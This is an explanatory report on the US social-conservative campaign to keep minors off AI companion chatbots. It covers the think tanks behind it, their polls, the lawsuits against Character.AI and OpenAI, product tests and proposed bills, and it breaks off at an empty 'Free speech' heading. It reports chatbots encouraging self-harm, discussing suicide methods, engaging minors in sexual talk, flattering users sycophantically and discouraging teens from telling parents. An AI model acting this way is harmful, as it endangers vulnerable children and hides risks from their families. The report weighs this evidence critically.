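# The US conservative campaign to bar minors from AI companion chatbots

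## Who is campaigning to keep children off AI companions, and how did the campaign begin?

Since 2025 a group of American social-conservative organisations has campaigned to bar under-18s from AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend, romantic partner or mentor. Two think tanks, the Institute for Family Studies (IFS) and the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), are at the centre of the campaign. IFS, in Charlottesville, Virginia, studies marriage and family life. EPPC, in Washington, applies Jewish and Christian moral tradition to law and politics. They and their allies have asked state legislatures and Congress to make technology companies keep children out, instead of leaving that to parents. Several states have since passed laws on chatbots. CBN News' *Parents Should Warn Kids About Robot 'Stranger Danger' After Chatbot Suicide Coaching* (2026) reported on November 10, 2026 that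 children's advocates were still hoping for a federal law.

### What counts as an AI companion

An AI companion runs on a large language model, the same technology behind ChatGPT, which generates text in response to what a user types. It counts as a companion because a company built it to be one or because a user treats it as one. ExcelinEd's *Safeguarding Students from AI Companions* (2025) describes chatbots that act like human friends or romantic partners, showing empathy and remembering personal details so that the exchange feels real. *AI Companions Are Harming Your Children* (Tutor and Dorsey, 2025) points out that many also start conversations, share photos and make voice calls.

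The campaigners' usual example is Character.AI, a service that offers thousands of human-like characters. A user can keep up a relationship with one of them for months, as Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, did before his suicide in February 2024. In November 2025 Character.AI began removing open-ended chat for minors in the United States, according to ABA Journal's *State Regulation*.

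It is not always clear which chatbots count as companions. The Ethics and Public Policy Center's *Model Legislation* (2025) separates companions from "multipurpose chatbots like ChatGPT or Grok". Yet Grok includes an animated girlfriend character, which Tutor and Dorsey list among the bad cases, and 16-year-old Adam Raine used ChatGPT before his suicide, a death that campaigners cite alongside Setzer's. California and New York define companions by how they behave. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*, their laws cover systems that simulate a continuing human-like relationship by asking for personal details and remembering them.

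Legislators who want to protect children from AI companions can ban access or restrict features. An access ban forbids companies to provide companions to minors at all, which in practice means checking users' ages. A feature restriction lets minors use a chatbot but forbids certain behaviour, such as claiming to be human or talking about sex. ExcelinEd, an education-policy group founded by former Florida governor Jeb Bush, calls keeping minors off companion platforms "the first and most effective step" and proposes duties of care and disclosure rules for states that still allow access.

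News coverage often confuses banning minors from AI companions with restricting the chatbots' features, and campaigners sometimes do too. When the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC) published its bill in October 2025, it said no legislation on the subject had yet become law. New York and California had both enacted companion laws that year. Either EPPC had missed them or it did not think feature restrictions counted.

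### What the three think tanks contribute

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) mostly contributes polls, reports and commentary. Michael Toscano runs its Family First Technology Initiative, where Jared Hayden has worked as a technology policy analyst and Daniel Cochrane, formerly of the Heritage Foundation, is a senior fellow. The IFS report *Patchwork or Consensus* reviewed the AI laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025 and concluded that they amount to a shared policy, not the confusing patchwork that the industry sees. That finding matters to the campaign because the patchwork complaint is the main argument for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. IFS also published *The Emerging AI Policy Consensus* (2026), an outside commentary that praises the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would ban AI companions for minors.

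No public record has come to light of IFS drafting a bill on AI companions or testifying for a named one. It does say on its *Family First Technology Initiative* page that it will "develop model policies," and Toscano claims a part in the models behind state laws on app stores, devices and social media. The closest known example is its support for Utah's HB 286, which would have required developers of the most advanced AI systems to publish plans for limiting harm to children and the public, but was not a companion ban. IFS's *Utah Poll* (2026) told the state's lawmakers that voters would back them if they passed strict AI legislation.

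The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC) wrote the campaign's model bill, a draft for state legislators to introduce. *The SAFE CHAT Act* (Lawrence and Morell, 2025) would bar minors from AI companions and require age verification. Chloe Lawrence is a policy analyst at EPPC, and Clare Morell is a fellow there who was already known for campaigning on children's use of phones and social media.

Heritage, the best known of the three, had called for much the same thing ten weeks earlier. On August 18, 2025, its analysts Annie Chestnut Tutor and Autumn Dorsey demanded, at a minimum, age verification for every companion app and urged the states and Congress to act. They particularly objected to app-store age ratings. Apple's store rated some AI friend apps for ages 4 and up and others for 17 and up, with no apparent standard for the difference.

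### From pornography sites to chatbots

Toscano traces IFS's interest in technology to 2019, when he and the institute's founder, Brad Wilcox, met several dozen mothers in Richmond, Virginia. The mothers told them that their children's electronic addiction was the biggest threat to their families. Toscano tells the story to Chris Bullivant in *Putting Family First in Technology*. Bullivant handles press for IFS, so this is the institute's own version of events.

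The first large project was a push for age checks on pornography sites. IFS, Morell, Heritage and others pressed states to require the checks and helped write the laws. When the industry challenged the Texas law in the Supreme Court, Wilcox filed a brief supporting it with academics including Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge, both known for their work on smartphones and teenagers. The Court upheld the law six to three in June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. EPPC presents its bill on AI companions as an extension of its work on pornography sites, and it advises states to rely on the *Paxton* ruling in court.

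The campaigners knew one another well before AI companions became the issue. On January 29, 2025, Toscano, Morell and three co-authors published a manifesto, "A Future for the Family", in the religious journal *First Things*. According to Angelus News, the sponsors of the wider initiative included IFS, EPPC, Heritage and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to the technology industry. *A New Pro-Family Tech Agenda for the Right* (2025), the accompanying IFS press release, urged social conservatives to govern together with the "tech right", the Silicon Valley wing of President Trump's coalition. Its list of subjects ranged from health care to smartphone design but did not include AI companions. Six weeks later, IFS made a submission to the White House on AI policy, summarised in *5 Pro-Family Proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan*. The submission complained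 of companies selling "sexual companions" and put protecting minors from AI harms last of five proposals, after a presidential council on technology and the family.

Others had proposed a ban before these groups did. By May 2025, five months before EPPC's bill, *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) was already warning against state proposals to ban minors' access altogether. The paper came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally opposes new restrictions on the industry.

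A fight over who may regulate AI turned a network with many interests into a campaign about AI. On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's budget package, with a clause that would have blocked state regulation of AI for ten years. A later Senate version let states regulate AI if they gave up federal money for broadband and AI. Both versions threatened the work of groups whose victories had come in state legislatures. IFS's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* listed some of the laws at risk: a Utah rule against advertising by mental-health chatbots, laws against pornographic deepfakes, and several laws that make AI companions disclose that they are not human.

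IFS signed letters, placed editorials and commissioned a poll. Toscano gives more of the credit to Republican Senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and to three Heritage analysts, including Tutor, for their published analyses of the bill. On July 1 Blackburn moved to strike the moratorium, and the Senate agreed, 99 to 1. Tutor's article on companions appeared seven weeks later.

By September, the hopes of January looked less realistic. In WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*, Brad Littlejohn, who also co-wrote the manifesto, described a day when technology executives dined with Trump at the White House while Hawley attacked AI companies at the National Conservatism Conference a few blocks away. Toscano and Morell also spoke at the conference, on a panel about technology and the family. Toscano still wanted the administration to bring both sides into government and let them bargain.

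### What the polls asked

IFS has backed its case with a series of polls. It surveyed adults under 40 about AI romance in 2024, but the policy polls began with the moratorium. It followed the June survey with *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* and a November *Poll* on a second attempt at preemption. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) then reported a larger survey, and *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* came after that. An advocate commissioned each poll and chose its questions.

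| Date and pollster | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, YouGov | 763 people who voted in 2024 | "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 55% oppose, 18% support, 27% not sure |
| September 2025, YouGov | 2,000 voting-age Americans | Prohibiting companies from "deploying AI chatbots that engage in sexual conversations with minors" | About 9 to 1 in favour |
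| November 2025, YouGov | 1,000 | Congress using "a military spending bill" to block state AI regulation | 57% oppose, 19% support, 24% unsure |
| December 2025, a different firm | About 6,200 voters, with extra interviews in six states | True or false: "AI chatbots can be good friends and companions for children" | 48% mostly or totally false, 8% mostly or totally true; the rest unsure or unfamiliar |
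| May 2026, YouGov | 1,000 | Government vetting of AI systems for safety before release | 82% support, 4% oppose |

The 9-to-1 figure is evidence of support for blocking sexual conversations with minors, but little evidence of support for keeping minors off companions altogether. A parent who would happily let a teenager use a companion with the sexual content blocked would also have answered yes. Questions in the same survey about a family's right to sue, a legal duty to act in users' interests, and what Congress should put first also drew about 90%. The question about Congress was a weak test of opinion because it set protecting children from "addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide" against stopping state laws that might burden technology companies.

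The December survey is more relevant. Besides the true-or-false item in the table, it found that 63% of registered voters opposed children having AI friends or companions. Another 30% thought them acceptable if they did not replace human friends, and 7% saw them as a real answer to childhood loneliness. These figures add up to 100%, so the 23% who would allow exceptions must be part of the 63%, leaving about 40% opposed outright. Toscano and Stone call this "overwhelming support for blocking and restricting access", which somewhat overstates the result. More than a third of voters would accept companions for children in some role, and those who oppose them do not necessarily want a law against them.

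The moratorium polls used plainer wording and deserve more trust on their narrower subject, though IFS overstated one result. It announced in November that majorities "across parties" rejected preemption, but its own breakdown showed only a plurality of Trump voters opposed, with 43% against, 25% in favour and 32% unsure.

### The allies, conservative and otherwise

In March 2026 much of the conservative side formed a joint lobby, the Alliance for a Better Future. Littlejohn, who had left EPPC for American Compass, a conservative economic-policy group, became its chairman. IFS's *Pro-family coalition launches to shield children from AI dangers* (2026) lists nine member groups, including IFS, Heritage, the American Principles Project, the Family Policy Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reported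 that the alliance planned to spend at least eight figures that year on advertising and on federal and state lobbying. Mitchell's *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* (2026) reported that the alliance had held 15 meetings on Capitol Hill within two weeks, and that its chief executive, Janet Vestal Kelly, wanted Hawley's GUARD Act in any federal AI law. Its opponents had more money, including two pro-industry groups with $100 million each, according to Mitchell. The alliance reaches the states partly through the Family Policy Alliance (2026), which promised to give its network of state family policy councils policy frameworks and advocacy tools.

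Two of the campaign's allies come from the older fight against pornography. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation supports the GUARD Act and, in *Victory! The GUARD Act Advances Out of Committee*, asks readers to press their legislators for it. Enough Is Enough, an internet-safety group led by Donna Rice Hughes, made a less specific appeal in January 2026. *EIE Urges States To Enact AI Chatbot Legislation to Protect Kids Online* called for state laws on chatbots and described New York's, which restricts chatbot features, but did not ask for a ban.

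The campaign also has looser support from outside the conservative movement. Moms for Liberty, which campaigns against teaching on race and LGBTQ themes in schools, has joined forces over children's access to chatbots with the American Federation of Teachers, a union it otherwise fights. *Conservative group, teacher's union team up on chatbots* (Jones, 2026) covers an event where the union's president, Randi Weingarten, said the two "haven't gotten along on almost anything". Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group outside the movement, co-wrote *AI Protections for Minors Will Help Us Beat China* with Littlejohn. Common Sense Media, a nonpartisan organisation that reviews media for families, supplies much of the research that EPPC and ExcelinEd quote. Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, works separately and offers legislators its own model bill, as its *Protecting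 Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* explains.

Bereaved parents have been the most visible witnesses. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, testified at a Senate hearing in September 2025 with Raine's father, Matthew, and a mother who appeared as Jane Doe, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. EPPC quoted Garcia when it published its bill, and the Alliance for a Better Future built its launch video around parents' testimony to Congress. Garcia has also supported measures short of a ban. *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243* (2025) recounts that she spoke in Sacramento on July 8, 2025, for a bill that sets safety rules for companions and lets minors keep using them.

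## What harm do the campaigners allege, and how strong is the evidence?

The campaigners' three main claims are that AI companions encourage children to harm themselves, talk to children about sex, and replace the people who help them grow up. Littlejohn and Hiner make all three in their article for IFS. They accuse chatbots of "coaching" teenagers to suicide, Meta of offering sexual banter to young children, and companions of replacing human relationships through flattery and "faux empathy".

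These claims need different kinds of evidence. Anyone can check whether a chatbot will talk about sex with a child by opening an account with a child's age, and people who think such talk is harmful in itself need no further proof. Showing that a chatbot is to blame for a suicide is harder, because it means working out what the child would have done without it. The claim about relationships is the hardest to test, since it concerns years of development and these products have been popular for only a few years.

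The alleged harm has at least a plausible mechanism. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a review by the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), a research arm of Virginia's legislature, says chatbots tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong. It attributes this sycophancy partly to training in which human feedback rewards some answers over others. Constant agreement may be pleasant for most people, but it is bad for someone who is suicidal or deluded. Long conversations may add to the danger. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told the Senate that safety instructions become less effective as a growing conversation crowds them out of the model's working memory.

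### The argument about China

Littlejohn and Hiner also argue that companions weaken the United States against China. They are answering Senator Ted Cruz and industry lobbyists, who warn that regulating AI companies would hand China the lead. They say children who depend on companions will lose the ability to communicate, control their emotions and think critically, and that a nation of such adults will be unfit to lead. They also say companies are putting scarce talent into the wrong products. For example, they accuse Meta, which spent $14.3 billion to bring in much of the team at Scale AI, an AI company, of using such talent to addict the young.

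The first part depends on the claim about relationships, so it is no stronger than the evidence for that claim. Littlejohn and Hiner argue from the example of social media, which they blame for a less attentive and less literate generation. JCOTS describes that evidence as unsettled: a 2019 survey of more than 80 reviews and key studies found a small negative correlation between teenagers' well-being and their use of digital technology, mostly in low-quality research. The second part is a fair point about incentives, but Littlejohn and Hiner give no figures for how much talent goes into companions. Keeping minors off companions would also not necessarily move engineers to defence or medicine, since companies could build companions for adults instead.

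### The suits against Character.AI

Much of the public case rests on lawsuits. Megan Garcia brought the best-known one, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, eight months after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died. She alleged that Sewell had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, that the chatbot had drawn him into sexual conversations, and that the company had no adequate safeguards when he spoke of suicide. The defendants were the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired both men.

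Garcia sued mainly under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective goods. She argued that the app was dangerous by design and that the company had failed to warn parents. The defendants replied that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She wrote that the court was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, but she left the question open. She allowed the product claims only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling was not a finding about how Sewell died.

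The case never reached a jury. A court filing of January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants, who also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The parties called it a "mediated settlement in principle" and did not disclose the terms, Dawn reported. The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

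The settlement does not establish that the chatbot caused the death or that the companies broke the law. Companies may settle because they expect to lose, or because they would rather not fight a bereaved mother in public even if they could win. The terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell which reason applied here. The settlement also left Conway's cautious ruling as the last ruling in the case on whether chatbot output is speech.

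Kentucky sued Character.AI the day after that filing. Its attorney general, Russell Coleman, accused the company of exposing children to sexual content and encouragement to self-harm while presenting the app as safe. The state is suing under its consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, so it can win by showing that the company misled parents or mishandled children's data, without proving that the app caused a particular death.

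### Character.AI's limits, bankruptcy and sale

By then Character.AI had already ended most of what the plaintiffs objected to. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit minors to two hours of chat a day, then lower the limit, and would also introduce a system for judging users' ages. Minors could still make videos and stories with the characters. Child-safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the age checks would work. This restriction came close to the access ban that EPPC had proposed the same month, but it was voluntary, so the company could drop it at any time.

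On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". This is some evidence that lawsuits and regulation can make a companion business hard to run, but the company did not say how much each factor contributed.

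The bankruptcy raised the question of who would get the users' conversations. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions on the sale, but the draft contract for bidders included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). On December 2 the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winning bidder for the platform, at a little over $32 million. Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) promises that the buyer will receive no accounts or data of under-18s and will maintain the company's safety standards, but it does not mention the limit on minors' chat. The sale still needs the court's approval, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8.

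Kentucky's suit can continue despite the company's bankruptcy. American bankruptcy law pauses most private suits against a bankrupt company but generally lets states keep enforcing their consumer-protection laws. However, the state would have to seek any money through the bankruptcy, along with the other creditors.

### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died. In *Raine v. OpenAI* they allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with Adam, offered to help write a note and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. Like Garcia, they argue product liability and negligence. Torney (2025) says in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* that Adam first used ChatGPT for his education, then for questions about careers, and later for emotional support and questions about the meaning of life. In November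 2025 OpenAI denied that it had caused the death. It said that Adam had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

Many similar suits have followed, and by December 1, 2026, a San Francisco court was handling 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT led Mathias to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). The families do not yet know whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

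On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, following Florida, which had sued in June. Of the eight attorneys general who sued in October, all but Arizona's are Republicans. Their suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of allegations filed eight times than to eight independent investigations. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The states also accuse the company of imitating human emotion to build dependency and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

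Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities what they tell the chatbot (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that its version for teenagers has safeguards against self-harm and sexual content, that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. But the lawsuits involve the few users who talk to it for hours, and the average is little guide to their experience.

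The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and to award penalties and damages. Some of their demands have little to do with children. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), for example, mentions a demand for limits on developing self-improving AI. The states' claims, like the families', are so far all allegations.

### How the suits help the campaign

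Parents who have sued over chatbots serve as witnesses for the campaign. Garcia and Matthew Raine returned to the Senate in April 2026, when a committee was about to consider the GUARD Act. With Maria Raine and another mother, Mandi Furniss, they wrote to the leaders of two committees in support of the bill. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* reported that hundreds of others signed the letter. The parents warned against proposals that would make families mainly responsible for keeping children safe. OpenAI liked a bill built around parental controls that Cruz and Senator Brian Schatz had just introduced.

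Campaigners also take examples from the complaints. Littlejohn and Hiner begin their case for the GUARD Act with "horrific stories" of teenagers and chatbots. The examples do not always fit the remedy, since a ban that covered only apps sold as companions would have left Adam Raine free to use ChatGPT. Littlejohn and Hiner avoid this problem by treating ChatGPT "in its current form" as a companion under the GUARD Act, but the ban would then cover a product that most teenagers use for other things.

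The suits could also offer an alternative to a ban. If courts treat a badly designed chatbot as a defective product, companies will have a financial reason to fix the design for everyone, including adults, and nobody will have to show an identity document. But a suit comes after the injury, the family has to prove that the design caused it, and the company has to be solvent enough to pay. The platform at the centre of the Garcia case is now being sold for about $32 million, down from a peak valuation of more than $1 billion.

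### How many teenagers use companions

The campaign's most repeated statistic is that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion. It comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a Common Sense Media report based on a survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17. NORC, the University of Chicago's survey organisation, conducted the survey in spring 2025. The questionnaire defined companions as digital friends or characters for conversations that feel personal, and excluded homework helpers and assistants that only answer questions. The 72% includes anyone who had used a companion at least once, while just over half of respondents used one a few times a month or more. About a third of users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. Nearly 40% said they had used social skills practised with a companion in real life, a result that campaigners quote less often.

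The definition depends on how a teenager uses a chatbot. Someone who talked to ChatGPT about a bad day could reasonably answer yes, and Torney testified that ChatGPT counts as a companion when people use it for emotional support. A Pew Research Center survey later in 2025, summarised by JCOTS, found that 64% of teenagers used chatbots of any kind, which is lower than Common Sense's 72% for companions alone. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Common Sense counted teenagers who had tried a companion at least once, while Pew counted those who used chatbots. Even so, the 72% shouldn't be read as the audience for apps like Character.AI. In Pew's survey, 59% used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI.

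A British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, also in the JCOTS review, found the same pattern, with companion use at 79% and ChatGPT as the favourite "companion". The high figures are therefore good evidence that teenagers confide in chatbots, but not that most of them use products built for romance or friendship. None of these surveys can show that chatbots cause harm, because a single round of questions cannot establish whether lonely teenagers turn to chatbots or chatbots make teenagers lonely.

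### What the product tests found

Common Sense has also tested the products with Brainstorm, a Stanford psychiatry laboratory. Testers opened accounts as teenagers and raised subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and sex. Torney reported the worst results for Meta AI, the chatbot built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. It responded appropriately in only about one in five conversations in which testers clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm. In one test, a tester posing as a 14-year-old described living on liquids and 1,200 calories a day, and the chatbot recommended weight-loss influencers. In another, it went along with an account of sexual contact with a teacher and never suggested telling an adult. *The Washington Post* reviewed the tests, and Torney testified that many of the results were independently corroborated.

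This is the campaign's best evidence, particularly on sexual talk, because it shows directly what the products did. It doesn't show how often they did it, since the testers were looking for failures and most teenagers never have a conversation like these. Test results also go out of date. Torney complained in September 2025 that parents had almost no control over Meta's chatbots, but by August 2026 Meta had announced settings that let parents block its AI characters. Common Sense still rated the leading chatbots, including Meta's, as high or unacceptable risks.

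A separate 2025 study, also in the JCOTS review, is more useful for judging a ban on companions because it compared them with other chatbots. Researchers simulated teenagers in crisis on 25 popular chatbots, 15 companions and 10 general-purpose assistants.

| Measure | General-purpose chatbots | AI companions |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response to a mental-health emergency | More than 80% | 22.2% |
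| Recognised a need for professional help | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |

On this evidence, the campaigners are right that companions are worse than ordinary chatbots, at least in an emergency. The test involved no real teenagers, so it could not measure how a bad answer affects a child.

### What studies of minors show

The best way to settle the question of cause would be to assign some teenagers to use companions and others not to, or to follow a large group for years and see whose friendships and mental health change. JCOTS describes no study of minors that did either. Besides the crisis test, its review describes two small qualitative studies from 2026. In one, researchers worked with a youth advisory board of Hispanic and Latino high-school students, who liked having support that was always available and did not judge them. The researchers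 warned that chatbots could replace human contact and set unrealistic expectations of other people.

The other study drew on 318 posts by self-described teenagers in a Reddit forum about Character.AI. The teenagers wrote that they began using chatbots for creative play or emotional support and ended up losing sleep, getting lower grades and withdrawing from friends, as the campaigners fear. But people who post about a problem are more likely to have one, so nobody can tell from the posts how common it is.

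Studies of adults provide slightly stronger evidence. In one experiment, researchers divided a representative sample of 3,000 people into groups that talked to different chatbots. Those whose chatbot agreed with them uncritically later found dealing with other people more of an effort and less satisfying. This is causal evidence for part of the claim about relationships, though the participants were adults and the experiment measured their feelings, not whether they lost friends. Another team read more than 390,000 messages from 19 users who said a chatbot had caused them serious psychological harm. When those users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or assisted it in almost 10%. The team selected users who reported harm, so the percentages do not apply to users in general.

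Individual cases like these and those in the lawsuits can show that a chatbot said something dangerous to a vulnerable person, but not how many people chatbots harm or whether they also prevent some suicides. JCOTS concluded that there is little scientific evidence that chatbots cause harm at the population level and limited evidence on minors, though there are documented harms to both adults and minors. It thought minors might well be more vulnerable because their self-control and judgement are still developing, but this is an inference from child psychology, not a measured effect of chatbots.

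JCOTS nevertheless advised Virginia to legislate. It argued that governments have often acted on unsafe products because of harm to individuals, and that waiting for conclusive research had failed with social media. But it saw no useful policy distinction between companions and other chatbots that people use for company, and it called age thresholds a "blunt instrument". It recommended rules on chatbot design to protect users of all ages.

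## What would the proposed ban do, and what are the objections?

EPPC's model bill, the SAFE CHAT Act, would make large companion platforms check that new users are adults and refuse service to anyone under 18. It imposes duties only on companies, so a parent who let a child use the parent's account would not violate it. But a parent could not give a company permission to serve the child, and the bill voids any waiver that a parent or minor signs.

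### What the SAFE CHAT Act covers

Under the text by Lawrence and Morell, a chatbot is an AI companion only if it simulates personal interaction in all of these ways:

- It has humanlike features, such as a distinct personality, voice or persona. The listed examples include a friend, a romantic partner, a celebrity, a mentor and a "spiritual being".
- It personalises the conversation or encourages continued use, for instance by drawing on what it knows about the user.
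- It raises questions, topics or advice that the user did not ask for and that go beyond a factual answer.
- It talks about matters personal to the user.

The platform must also have more than 10 million registered users worldwide.

Suppose a 15-year-old boy wants to talk about a recent breakup. On a companion platform with 20 million users, he chooses a girlfriend character that remembers him, asks unprompted whether he has eaten, and discusses his feelings. This meets every part of the definition, so the platform would have to turn him away.

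If he takes the breakup to a general-purpose chatbot instead, it is less clear whether the ban would apply. The conversation is personal, and the chatbot may well remember earlier ones and volunteer advice, so the answer would depend on whether it has a distinct personality. ChatGPT lets users choose from personalities such as "candid" and "quirky", according to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), and a court might find that enough. The Ethics and Public Policy Center says its bill leaves general-purpose chatbots out, but the text exempts internet providers, general search engines and cloud services, and does not mention general-purpose chatbots. A state that wanted to leave them out would do well to add an exemption. Virginia's legislative researchers, who doubted that companions are a useful legal category, would probably say the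 problem is the distinction between companions and general-purpose chatbots.

Finally, suppose he finds the same girlfriend character on an independent companion app with 2 million users. The bill would not apply, whatever the character said to him. The threshold spares small developers the cost of age checks, but it also means that a teenager turned away by the big platforms could still use a smaller app.

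### How the SAFE CHAT Act would work

A platform could check age with a driving licence or other state ID, a government digital ID, a military ID, a bank account, or any other commercially reasonable method that reliably shows the user is an adult. Whoever checked the user's age could not keep identifying information after granting access, "except as necessary for ongoing age verification compliance".

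If a minor got an account anyway, the contract behind it would be void, even if the company didn't know the user's age. Terms of service often include an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The bill would void those clauses too, along with any limits on the company's liability.

A state attorney general could investigate and sue over knowing or reckless violations under the state's existing law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Minors and parents could also sue, including over negligent violations, and could claim for emotional distress and legal fees. If the violation was knowing or reckless, they would receive their actual damages or $10,000, whichever was greater. A consistent pattern of such violations could also bring punitive damages.

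The $10,000 minimum would make these cases much easier to win than the suits against Character.AI and OpenAI, because a family would not have to prove that the chatbot caused a death. The family would still have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly let a child use the chatbot. A company that had made reasonable efforts to comply would have a complete defence, so it would probably not be liable if a teenager got past a sound age check with an older brother's licence.

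### How the GUARD Act changed

The federal bill, the GUARD Act, has two versions. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) is the text Hawley introduced on October 28, 2025, and the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) is the narrower text that came out of committee. The bill would bar minors from companion chatbots and restrict some features of chatbots in general. It has no minimum number of users, so it would cover the small app in the example. Neither version would let families sue.

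| Provision | As introduced | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an AI companion | Gives adaptive, humanlike responses and is designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, therapy or other emotional interaction | Simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and either shows lasting affection or engages with emotional disclosures, or has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity |
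| Who must prove their age | Users of any chatbot, except narrow single-purpose ones | Users of AI companions |
| Accepted proof | Government ID or another reliable commercial method | Also bank, device or app-store accounts tied to verified ID |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Crime concerning sexual content | Knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that "poses a risk" of soliciting minors into sexually explicit conduct | Knowingly or recklessly offering one that engages minors in such conduct or describes it to them erotically |
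| Crime concerning suicide and violence | Covers chatbots that encourage or promote either, to users of any age | Covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors |
| Maximum fine | $100,000 per offence | $250,000 per offence |
| State laws | Laws at least as protective stay in force | The same |

Both versions also forbid any chatbot to claim to be human or to be a licensed professional, such as a therapist.

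Littlejohn and Hiner read the original text as covering ChatGPT. According to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, the committee's bill distinguishes companions from chatbots like ChatGPT. The amended text draws that distinction less clearly. If a general-purpose chatbot consoled the boy about his breakup, it would be engaging with an emotional disclosure, and a prosecutor could argue that it was simulating an emotional interaction. A chatbot could meet the amended definition more easily than EPPC's, because the amended one offers alternatives while EPPC's requires every element.

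A company with a general-purpose chatbot might not have to shut teenagers out, because it could make the chatbot impersonal enough with them that it no longer counted as a companion. Littlejohn and Hiner want minors to have this kind of chatbot, without the humanlike features that encourage dependence. For such a product, the access ban would work much like a restriction on features.

Hawley himself has blurred the difference between the bill's ban and its feature restrictions. Cruz worried in committee that the bill would ban all chatbots for minors. Hawley answered that it stops chatbots from pushing sexually explicit material on minors or encouraging self-harm. That describes the feature restrictions but omits the ban. Brown (2026), in *How a Bill Banning AI Companions for Kids Could Usher in Widespread*, called the answer "incredibly disingenuous", though Brown's criticism relied on the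 definition that the committee had just replaced.

### Who opposes the ban

Some opponents represent the industry directly. NetChoice is a trade association whose members include Meta and TikTok, and Chamber of Progress describes itself as a tech industry association. ITIF and the R Street Institute are think tanks, but they are described as "tech-backed" in a headline on R Street's own site (*Tech-backed think tanks join on letter opposing Senate chatbot bill*). The libertarian opponents are the Cato Institute, the Reason Foundation and *Reason*, the magazine where Brown writes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) campaigns for privacy and free expression online and often criticises technology companies.

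### Free speech

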